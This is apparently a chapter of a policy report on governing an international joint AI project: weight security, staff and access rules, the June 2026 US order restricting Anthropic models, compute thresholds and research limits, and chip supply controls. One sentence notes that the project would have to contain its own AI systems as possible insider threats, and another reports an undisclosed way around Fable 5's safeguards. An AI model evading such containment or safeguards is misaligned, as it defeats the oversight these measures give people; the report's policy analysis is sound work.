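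Later assessments suggest that developers have far to go. Thiergart guessed in a May 2025 talk (*Security*) that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. Belfield wrote two months later that none had reached SL3. Anthropic's main security standard in 2025 covered state hackers only when they used broad, untargeted techniques, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that security varies between companies and that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

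The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to reach the top security level within six months of deciding to do so, by 2028 or 2029, which is about when Altman expects early superintelligence. Buildings and chips take the longest, and manufacturers need years to add security features to a new chip. A joint project would have to order both before its members had settled many other questions.

The draft standard would also make it hard to spread the project across several countries. Thiergart and colleagues would keep the weights in sealed enclaves, each inside one building, and staff would have to carry any large transfer between enclaves on encrypted disks. They accept that this might make it impossible to train one model at several sites. "Intelsat for AGI" would put half its data centres outside the United States so that no country could seize the project. If the project had to train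 each model at a single site, the partners might have to choose between protection against seizure and the largest possible training run.

After the incidents of 2026, any such project would also have to keep the AI systems themselves contained, which the draft standard treats as possible insider threats.

### MAGIC's rules for staff

MAGIC is meant to be among the most secure places on Earth. Guards would patrol an isolated site with biometric locks and cameras, and its computers would have no connection to the internet. The work would be divided so that each scientist knew only part of it. Scientists would undergo strict background checks and let the project monitor their private lives. Anyone who revealed classified information could go to prison. After leaving, scientists could not work on similar AI projects.

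These rules would make it harder to recruit. The Manhattan Project persuaded leading scientists to move to the desert, but only for a few years and during a war. MAGIC might need its staff for decades. Thiergart says that none of the engineers at today's companies want to move to a remote site, and that American security clearances take too long for the industry. She expects extreme compartmentalization to reduce productivity more than competing companies could withstand. A monopoly could withstand a larger loss, but it would still need to solve alignment before somebody broke the ban.

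The limit on later employment might put off the best candidates most. Under MAGIC's worldwide ban, its former scientists could not legally build frontier AI elsewhere, so the rule would mainly restrict their work on less capable systems. If interpreted broadly, the rule could end a scientist's career in AI and would conflict with the law in places such as California, which does not enforce most clauses of this kind. The project could define the forbidden work narrowly and pay people while the restriction lasted. Even then, it could punish a former employee who joined a foreign programme only if it could find and reach them.

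Because centralised, secret research could slow progress on safety, Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that MAGIC could instead be a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. More people could then work near home and pursue different ideas, but guards would have more sites to protect and more secret information would pass between sites.

### Members, outsiders and access

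Each new member state would want its own people inside the project. Suppose, for illustration, that each person able to copy the weights had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking them in any year, independently of the others. The risk of a leak would be about 3% a year with 30 such people and about 95% with 3,000. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought so deep a cut unnecessary or impractical. If each of the nine founders of "Intelsat for AGI" sent three people, they would take 27 places on a list of 30, leaving three for engineers.

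MAGIC would combine broad membership with narrow access. This would limit leaks, but most members would have to rely on the project's assurances that its models were safe. Secrecy on this scale can keep information from even senior politicians. Truman, for example, received his first full briefing on the atomic bomb nearly two weeks after he became president.

Governments outside the laboratory would also want to check how well it guarded the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that monitors can follow every use of a model only if its weights stay in a few known places. If the project's staff could secretly copy the weights, nobody could be sure that monitors saw every use. The other parties to an agreement would therefore need proof that the security worked, but the project would be reluctant to show them how it worked.

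Better software could ease part of the conflict. A reviewer could use a model through an interface that did not allow copying, or send in a program to examine the weights and receive only a short result. But the project would own the computers that ran the program and could falsify the result, so reviewers would need some of their own people inside to check the equipment.

The partner governments could appoint a few resident reviewers, who would see everything relevant to safety but report only their conclusions. Nuclear inspectors already work under similar limits. The governments would have to trust their reviewers, and the reviewers would need the right to tell every partner about a danger without the director's permission. Outside scientists could check published results and experiment on weaker models, but they could not test the strongest ones.

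### How the United States shut out its wartime partners

Junior partners would also have to worry about losing access later. British scientists had helped to show that an atomic bomb was feasible, and in August 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Quebec to pool their countries' work. They also agreed that neither country would use the bomb without the other's consent. Canada, which supplied uranium and hosted a joint laboratory in Montreal, had a seat on the committee that oversaw the partnership. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full collaboration after the war.

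In August 1946 the US Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which forbade Americans to share most nuclear information with any other country, including Britain and Canada. Most members of Congress did not know about the wartime agreements, because the leaders had kept them secret. Earlier that year Canada had exposed a Soviet spy ring, and British police had arrested Alan Nunn May, a physicist at the Montreal laboratory. The news strengthened support for tight control. In 1948 Britain gave up its right to be consulted before the United States used the bomb.

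Britain started its own bomb programme in January 1947, with some scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and tested a weapon in October 1952. Close nuclear cooperation with the United States resumed only in 1958, after Britain had built a hydrogen bomb. The American law was meant to stop nuclear knowledge from spreading, but it gave an ally another reason to build its own bomb.

A joint AI project that expelled a partner could create a rival in the same way. The partner's scientists would take home what they knew about the methods, and its government would have a strong reason to use that knowledge. A public treaty would protect junior members better than the secret agreements protected Britain, because legislators would know about the commitments before passing a law that broke them. The protection would still be incomplete, since under American law Congress can override a treaty with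 a later statute.

### The June 2026 access order

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, without a new law, to bar every foreign national from its two most capable AI models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order covered people inside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, chiefly against use in hacking. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around those safeguards, but said that the government's letter gave no details and that the flaw was minor.

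The Commerce Department had used its power over exports to require a licence before any foreign person could use the models, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. On 26 June the department exempted the company's foreign employees and some trusted partners, but only for Mythos 5. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that the department reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

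The order may have exceeded the department's powers. Mayer Brown notes that the department had advised in three earlier opinions that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill then before Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but even a successful lawsuit could take longer than the 18 days the order lasted.

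A joint project with laboratories in the United States would employ many of the people such an order covers. Its non-American scientists, reviewers and managers could lose access in one evening, while their governments still held their shares and votes. American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague as an export, even within the same office. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that these "deemed exports" can include indirect use through a company's internal tools. A project that used its own models throughout its research might have to stop all work until it had separated its staff by nationality.

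Safety checks would suffer too. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that excluding allies and their safety institutes weakens the evidence about AI risks. It reports that the EU negotiated for weeks to get access to Mythos, then lost it within days of Anthropic's offer. Even after the order ended, Anthropic reportedly declined in September to give Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, early access to Mythos 5.1, although similar American organisations received it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so allied access seems to depend partly on each company's choice.

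The University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. For a joint project, the founding treaty should name the staff and reviewers whom no member may exclude, and the US Congress should exempt them in export law before the project starts work. Britain's experience suggests that junior members should also keep something the project needs, such as a working data centre or one of the keys to the model weights.

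## Restricting advanced AI research outside the project

Good security could stop outsiders from copying the project's models, but not from building similar ones. The member states would therefore have to limit what companies, universities and individuals could do on their own. They could require licences for large training runs, ban such runs, ban the release of model weights, or restrict research itself.

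### Four kinds of rule

Licensing is the mildest restriction. Before starting a training run above a compute threshold, a developer would have to convince a regulator that the run was safe. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) compares this to how American agencies approve aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors. Existing laws require less. California, for example, makes large developers publish safety plans if they train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but they don't need permission to train them.

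A ban on outside training runs above the threshold would give the project its exclusivity. The ban would directly affect only the few companies that can pay for such runs, at least while the threshold stayed high.

A ban on releasing weights would also cover models that developers had already trained. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a release matters so much because a frontier model that may take 10,000 or more chips to train can run on only a few, and because a government could hardly prove to others that it had deleted every copy.

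This ban would also hinder outside scientists, who need open-weight models for their experiments. Even Anthropic's automated alignment researchers used one in theirs. Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, so the Chinese government might think the ban was aimed at them.

Limits on research would affect the most people, because many new methods need little compute. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed about half of these innovations with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. To stop such work, governments would have to supervise university departments and small firms that never train frontier models.

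### The 2025 draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to ban superintelligence, turned these ideas into a draft treaty in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with these limits on training:

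| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer reports all code and data in advance, uses only approved techniques, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The upper limit is low enough that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it by mid-2025. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took about three times as much compute as the limit allows. People could not heavily retrain these models but could keep using them, since Scher and colleagues see no practical way to recall the ones with open weights. The coalition's technical body could make exceptions for uses it considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medicine.

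The draft also restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train;
- ways to train a model across scattered sites or otherwise get around the thresholds;
- designs for better AI chips;
- better ways to manufacture those chips.

The technical body would decide which advanced AI research outside the project could continue under supervision and which would have to stop. States could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted unless it also improved AI's general abilities.

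Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They consider it necessary because AI improves through both more compute and better methods, so if governments restricted only one, progress would continue through the other.

The draft would halt work on superintelligence everywhere, perhaps for decades, rather than create a joint project. It does mention a globally monitored project among the possible conditions for ending the halt. Members of a joint project could impose the same limits on everyone else, though any methods that leaked from the project would weaken those limits.

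### Why a fixed threshold weakens

Suppose a model takes C₀ FLOP to train today and algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of g each year. After t years, training an equally capable model will take C₀ / gᵗ FLOP. The table starts from 10²⁶ FLOP and uses a range of published estimates of g.

| Efficiency growth per year (g) | Compute needed after three years | Time until the model needs less than 10²⁴ FLOP |
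|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.2 years |
| 6 | 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.6 years |
| 16 | 2.4 × 10²² FLOP | 1.7 years |
| 60 | 4.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.1 years |

After three years, the draft treaty would still ban the model if efficiency had tripled each year. If efficiency had grown sixfold each year, a developer could train the model with the inspectors' approval. With 16-fold annual growth, a developer could train it secretly in about 18 days on 16 H100s, the largest group of chips the draft would leave unmonitored. With 60-fold annual growth, a developer wouldn't need permission to train it.

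To keep up, officials would have to halve the threshold every seven or eight months at the slowest of these rates, and every three months at a 16-fold annual rate. Under the draft, the head of the technical body could lower it immediately in an emergency, but the looser limit would return after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved the change. It would be safer to let the threshold fall on a fixed schedule unless both countries agreed to stop it.

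A fixed threshold would also take more work to administer over time. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Regulators would have to examine more and more runs above the threshold, while equally capable models trained with less compute would fall below it.

Training compute is an imperfect guide to capability, even among models released at about the same time. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, both in 2025. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have covered Grok 4 but not GPT-5, which scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index of general capability. In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that roughly equalled Grok 4's score with about 1/86 of the compute. Epoch AI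 calls its compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but the Grok 4 estimate would have to be very wrong to explain a gap that large.

Models can also do better on hard problems if they run for longer, and a limit on training does nothing about that.

### Why the estimates of efficiency differ

The estimate of three times a year comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and co-authors, which covered models released between 2012 and 2023 and counted only pre-training, the first and usually largest phase of training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists several other estimates of three or four times a year. The figure of about six comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one measure of capability and looks for newer models that match older ones with less compute.

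The highest estimates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training, the later phase in which developers teach models to reason through problems. For each level of capability, MIRI fitted a trend line to the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and 60-fold a year on an average that gave more weight to the lines MIRI trusted most. MIRI forecast a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would lie between 2-fold and 200-fold.

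MIRI measured how quickly a capability becomes cheaper after someone first reaches it. Part of that saving comes from later developers training on an earlier model's answers. MIRI's figure is a reasonable guide to how fast outsiders could follow a joint project that let them use its models, but it probably overstates how fast they could advance with nothing to copy.

Better training data may explain much of the rest, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. If so, a ban on new algorithms would miss an important source of progress unless it also covered methods for improving data. The draft treaty includes these methods in its list of techniques that need approval.

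Efficiency may also grow more slowly for small developers. An earlier estimate put the gain over ten years at 22,000-fold, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that it might be only 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP, or about 35% a year. Most of the improvement at larger scales came from switching to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If this is right, outsiders limited to small training runs would gain much less from new methods, and a threshold would last longer than the table suggests. But the threshold might also look secure for years and then fail suddenly after a single discovery. Epoch AI points out that the evidence comes from experiments of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, which the researchers extrapolated to runs 100,000 times larger.

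An Epoch AI author guesses that efficiency grows about tenfold a year, with a likely range of 2 to 50 times. Negotiators could not responsibly base a treaty on one number from that range. They could instead regularly test the best models trained below the threshold, and lower the threshold when those models became too capable. This would work only if inspectors saw the best models, and a developer with something to hide would not submit them.

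All these rates apply when research is legal. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut the effort devoted to frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If efficiency then grew at a tenth of its former pace, a model whose training compute would have fallen below the 10²⁴ limit in 2.6 years would take 26 years to reach it. Progress might not slow that much, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the most promising ideas. Scher calls his figure speculative, and he works for MIRI, which favours the restrictions. Even so, a compute threshold alone might work for only a few years, which is why MIRI wants to limit research as well.

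### The burden on ordinary research

A licensing rule with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would affect a handful of companies. A threshold of 10²⁴ would affect dozens of developers, and a threshold of 10²² would begin to affect any laboratory that could use 16 H100s for a little over a week. Under the draft, a university that wanted to train a language model with 10²³ FLOP would have to hand over its code and data, then wait for inspectors from two foreign governments to visit.

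Officials could not keep lowering the compute threshold forever. Barnett expects compute limits to become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card can train a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to do so even if they could.

Research limits might keep efficiency from reaching that point, but reviewers would find it hard to tell which research to stop. The Google researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 were working mainly on translation, a specific application of the kind the draft encourages, so a reviewer would probably have approved their proposal. By one estimate, their design reduced the compute needed by a factor of seven, equivalent to about two years of normal progress in one step.

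The approved list could also block methods that would make AI safer. LawZero's Scientist AI, for instance, might need a technique that nobody had approved. The technical body could grant an exception for safety work, but its officials would get the blame for a dangerous approval and little credit for a useful one, so they would tend to refuse. A right of appeal to outside scientists, with a deadline of a few weeks, would help correct that.

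### How fast capability reaches outsiders

The lag between open-weight and closed models gives a rough idea of how long the project's lead would last without restrictions. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It had earlier estimated three months. The gap is wider in hacking ability, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October. *How far behind are open models* argues that public tests understate the gap by almost half, so the true average may be closer to eight months.

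Even an eight-month lead would be too short for a cautious project. If the project stopped for a safety review at every doubling of effective compute, outsiders could catch up well before it finished.

Making the project exclusive would lengthen outsiders' lag, because many of them depend on the companies they are following. In a technique called distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the stronger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. The developer needs only enough access to ask the stronger model questions, not its weights.

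The project could block distillation by keeping its models private and releasing only results, such as the formula for a new drug. This would disappoint member governments that wanted their own businesses and hospitals to use the models. If the project sold access instead, it could watch for customers who asked suspiciously many questions, but a rival could avoid notice by spreading its questions over thousands of accounts.

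Employees who leave can also spread what they know. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and it is now one of OpenAI's closest rivals. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They also quote David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with the compute to develop a frontier model.

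If governments closed companies' frontier AI programmes, many of the researchers would need new jobs. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States and other countries paid its weapons scientists to do civilian work, partly to keep them from selling their skills abroad. A joint project could employ many of the best AI researchers, which is an advantage over a simple ban.

### Earlier attempts to suppress research

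In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard, who feared a German atomic bomb, asked colleagues not to publish work on nuclear chain reactions. This attempt at a voluntary agreement failed because one capable laboratory, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris, would not join and published anyway. Within days of the group's April paper, German physicists wrote to their government about the possibility of a bomb.

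Szilard had more success in 1940, after war had broken out. He withheld results showing that graphite would work well in a reactor, and American journals agreed to hold back other sensitive papers. According to an official history quoted by Mark and Scher, German scientists measured graphite themselves, got a wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Secrecy kept the correct result from them, but this mattered so much only because their own measurement was wrong.

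If leading AI researchers suddenly stopped publishing, foreign governments would probably infer that their work had become secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on nuclear fission. He guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb and urged Stalin to start a Soviet programme.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which shut Britain and Canada out of American nuclear work, also made secrecy the default at home. Information about making nuclear weapons was "born secret", meaning it became secret as soon as anyone thought of it, even a private citizen with no access to government files, unless officials released it. The best-known challenge to the rule came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a small magazine, planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb worked. Its reporter, Howard Morland, had worked out the design from public sources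 and interviews. A federal judge blocked publication for about six months, until a newspaper in Wisconsin printed a letter with much of the same information. The government then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule was constitutional.

Nuclear weapons have nevertheless spread slowly. Nine states have them, and no terrorist group is known to have built one. Secrecy may have helped, but so did the scarcity of plutonium and enriched uranium, which are far harder to buy than AI chips.

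Cryptography is a closer match to AI research, since both produce mathematics and software. In 1977 an employee of the US National Security Agency warned the organisers of a scientific meeting that presenting cryptography papers might break arms-export law. The researchers presented them anyway. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, had already discovered public-key encryption, which now protects most internet traffic. GCHQ kept the discovery secret, but American academics made it independently within a few years.

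The US government still restricted exports of encryption software in the 1990s, but by then people could copy it over the internet. Philip Zimmermann released a free encryption program in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years without bringing charges. Businesses wanted encryption too, and by 2000 the government had removed most of the controls.

In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked colleagues to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers around the world appear to have complied until a conference at Asilomar, California, the following February. Scientists there replaced the pause with safety rules but kept a ban on the most dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms.

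The biologists' pause lasted about seven months, the field was small, and public agencies paid for most of the work. Biologists did not have to give up a product with hundreds of millions of users, as some AI companies might. AI researchers might accept a similar pause if they expected it to be short and had helped to design it, but an exclusive project would require them to stop indefinitely while a favoured group continued.

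### Free speech

American courts would probably accept the milder rules and resist the strictest. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment's protection of speech probably covers the algorithms people write to train AI but not model weights. People use algorithms to explain ideas, whereas weights are instructions to a machine. In the 1990s, courts made a similar distinction between encryption code that programmers could read and the version that computers ran. Mark and Scher expect judges to accept a licensing system if Congress creates it and developers can appeal.

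In the United States, a ban on publishing research would be a "prior restraint", an order that blocks speech in advance. Courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional, so the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. It could do so for a paper containing working instructions for causing a catastrophe, but not easily for one showing how to cut training compute by 10%. Yet many such savings would together make the compute threshold ineffective. A treaty would not solve this problem, because it can't override the Constitution.

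Congress would have a stronger legal case for regulating experiments than publications. It could require a licence to test new training methods on more than a certain number of chips, attach conditions to public research grants, and leave people free to write about their ideas. Fewer ideas would prove useful if nobody could test them at scale. But theoretical work would continue, and a secret developer abroad could read it.

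China could censor research much more easily than the United States could. American negotiators would have to explain why they could promise less than their Chinese counterparts, and Chinese officials might suspect that openly published American research was helping a hidden programme.

### Would research go underground?

Critics fear that a ban would take frontier research away from companies that at least publish safety reports and leave it to people who ignore the law. Governments would also learn less about what is possible, because intelligence agencies rely partly on published papers. Some researchers might move to countries outside the agreement, where Barnett expects they would be hard to monitor.

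Supporters can reply that most people and nearly all large investors obey the law. Those who broke it would work more slowly, because they couldn't recruit openly, compare results with other laboratories or easily test their ideas at scale. Scher cites industry researchers who say many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. A secret discovery also helps only the group that made it, at least until it leaks, while public research helps every developer, including criminals and hostile states.

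I find the reply convincing for large projects, but less so for a small group looking for an entirely new approach.

AI may weaken the case for research limits, because the limits depend on officials being able to follow the work of a few thousand people, and AI agents that could do the same work are easy to copy and hard to find. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before anyone trains a model that can automate AI research. That may leave little time, given how quickly AI is taking over research work at Anthropic.

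## Controlling the supply of AI chips

Anyone can copy a research paper or an AI agent in seconds, but the chips an agent runs on take months to make. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is therefore easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models. Thousands of chips in one place use so much power that they are hard to hide. Officials can count them and keep them from particular buyers, and only a few companies can make them. If those companies' governments worked together, they could supply the joint project and deny everyone else enough chips to compete with it.

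### From silicon to data centre

To make AI chips, a lithography machine uses light to print circuit patterns on a disc of silicon, one layer at a time. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that use it. Factories can make fairly advanced chips on older machines by printing the same layer several times, but this is slower and spoils more chips.

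TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the leading AI processors, including those that Nvidia designs. Ordinary memory can't supply these processors with data fast enough, so packaging plants mount stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them on a shared base. Other companies build the finished chips into servers, often eight to a server, and data centre operators install thousands of these servers.

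| Step | Main firms | Approximate share, 2025 | Use as a control point |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | 100% | Strong but slow, because it affects only future factories |
| Making the most advanced processors | TSMC | 90% | Strong |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly 100% together, SK Hynix over half | Strong |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with ASE and Amkor | Mostly TSMC | Strong, and a good place to register chips |
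| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD | Nvidia over 60% of AI compute | Moderate, because designers know their first customers but not always the final ones |
| Servers | Foxconn, Quanta, Dell, Supermicro | Foxconn about 40%, by its own account | Weak, because there are many builders and resellers |
| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and many smaller firms | No dominant firm | Useful for checking chips after delivery |

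The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, controls equipment that can help a state build a bomb. Belfield notes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of these goods, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three.

An inspectorate that wanted to count every new chip should start at the packaging plants, where the chips are finished but not yet sold on. It would also need to know who ordered them. In 2024 analysts found a TSMC-made processor inside a Huawei AI chip, although American rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. Factories must now presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI processors unless they can show otherwise. A US rule of November 2026 gives them fewer ways to do so when the customer is not an approved designer, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

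### How many chips a training run needs

The number of chips in a training run is

N = C / (p × u × T)

where C is the training compute, p is the chip's top speed, u is the share of that speed the developer actually achieves, and T is the length of the run in seconds.

An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. If a developer achieves 40% of that for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, each chip contributes about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP then takes about 32,000 chips, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 320.

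The larger group would draw roughly 50 megawatts with its cooling, as much as a town uses. The smaller would fill 40 servers and could fit in a warehouse. A developer could use even fewer chips by taking longer, since a year-long run needs only a quarter as many as a 90-day run. Faster chips also reduce the number needed.

Each year, better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given capability. The table shows how many H100s a developer would need to train, in 90 days, a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today.

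| Efficiency growth per year | Today | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 32,000 | 10,700 | 3,600 | 1,200 |
| 6-fold | 32,000 | 5,400 | 890 | 150 |
| 16-fold | 32,000 | 2,000 | 130 | 8 |

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI chips had the combined power of more than 15 million H100s at the start of 2026. A secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use about one chip in 470, so even now a count would have to be very accurate to reveal it. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use one in 47,000, which a count of that many chips would probably miss. Controlling supply can therefore keep outsiders from the largest training runs for a few years, but not from small ones. Belfield accepts that major algorithmic improvements would make his proposals "much less motivating".

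### Chips compared with enriched uranium

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise this to between 3% and 5% for most power stations and about 90% for a bomb. Pakistan and North Korea both built centrifuge plants with the help of stolen or smuggled designs and parts. No country has yet built a complete supply chain for the best AI chips by itself. Even ASML depends on German mirrors and American light sources.

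AI chips are easier to track than uranium because each is a separate object that can have a serial number, whereas inspectors must weigh uranium and measure its enrichment. But the amount of uranium needed for a bomb is more stable than the number of chips needed for a given AI capability, which may fall sixfold a year. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for a bomb.

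Twenty-five kilograms of highly enriched uranium would fit in a large soft-drink bottle, and its weak radiation is easy to shield. Thirty-two thousand running chips are much harder to hide. But chips give off no heat or radiation when they are switched off and boxed, so a state could store them for years before using them.

AI chips in constant use begin to fail within a few years, and newer chips usually make them uneconomic before then, whereas uranium-235 lasts for hundreds of millions of years. A state that could no longer buy new chips would slowly lose its computing power, which gives suppliers a lasting influence that uranium exporters don't have. But a developer can use the same 320 chips to train another model as soon as the first is finished, while a bomb destroys its uranium.

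Civilian use of AI chips is the hardest problem. Reactor fuel can't be used in a bomb without further enrichment, so inspectors can infer something about its purpose from the enrichment level. But the same AI chips can switch from analysing hospital scans to training a forbidden model within hours. Inspectors would therefore have to check what installed chips were doing as well as where they were.

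### The chips already sold

Limits on new sales would leave the existing stock in place. Suppose owners retired a fifth of it each year. After three years, chips with the computing power of 6 million H100s would remain, enough for nearly 190 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at the same time.

Nvidia's sales records could help inspectors trace many of the AI chips already sold, though not those that middlemen had resold. Governments could then require owners to register their old chips before buying new ones. Most large data centres would probably comply because they need regular deliveries to stay competitive, but a covert developer who already had enough chips would have no reason to register them.

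Similarly, under the November 2026 rule, a foreign data centre that starts using chips it already owns to serve Chinese companies on a large scale may need American permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that were already doing so had 90 days to get a licence or risk losing access to future exports.

### US export controls and the H200

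The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have introduced a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration declined to enforce it and formally repealed most of it in November 2026.

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is about as fast as the H100 but has more memory, and is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In January the Commerce Department began considering applications case by case. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), exports to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers, US laboratories had to test the chips, and the government charged a 25% tariff as they passed through the country.

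By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia H200s and comparable AMD chips to Chinese buyers. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million, according to licensing records released in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). About 31% were for four companies that the Pentagon links to the Chinese military, including Alibaba and Tencent.

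Far fewer chips reached Chinese buyers than the United States had approved. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that buyers had received none by May and that an American official described shipments in July as very few. Beijing then held up the rest, and in November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for Chinese approval, according to people who spoke to Reuters for CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

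These figures are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion in Chinese sales of the H200 and related chips for the quarter that ended on 25 October. If that paid for 600,000 chips, each cost $4,000, a small fraction of the normal price. Nvidia may have recorded some sales in another quarter, or may not yet have received payment for everything in Hong Kong. The estimate of 600,000 could also be wrong.

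Whatever the exact number, it is large compared with the thresholds in proposed treaties. Ten thousand H200s could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, 30 times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. If one developer could connect all 600,000, they could perform nearly 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time, almost twice the amount for which "Intelsat for AGI" would require permission.

On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed H200 chips to China and gave no reason. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had already refused most deliveries. Chinese companies could still buy weaker chips, and limiting the speed of each chip doesn't limit how much compute a buyer can assemble. CNA reports that three Chinese companies ordered more than 3 million of one Nvidia model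 designed to comply with the controls.

### Rented chips and the November rule

Chinese companies had also been renting chips they couldn't buy. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, partly because data centres there sold computing time to China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

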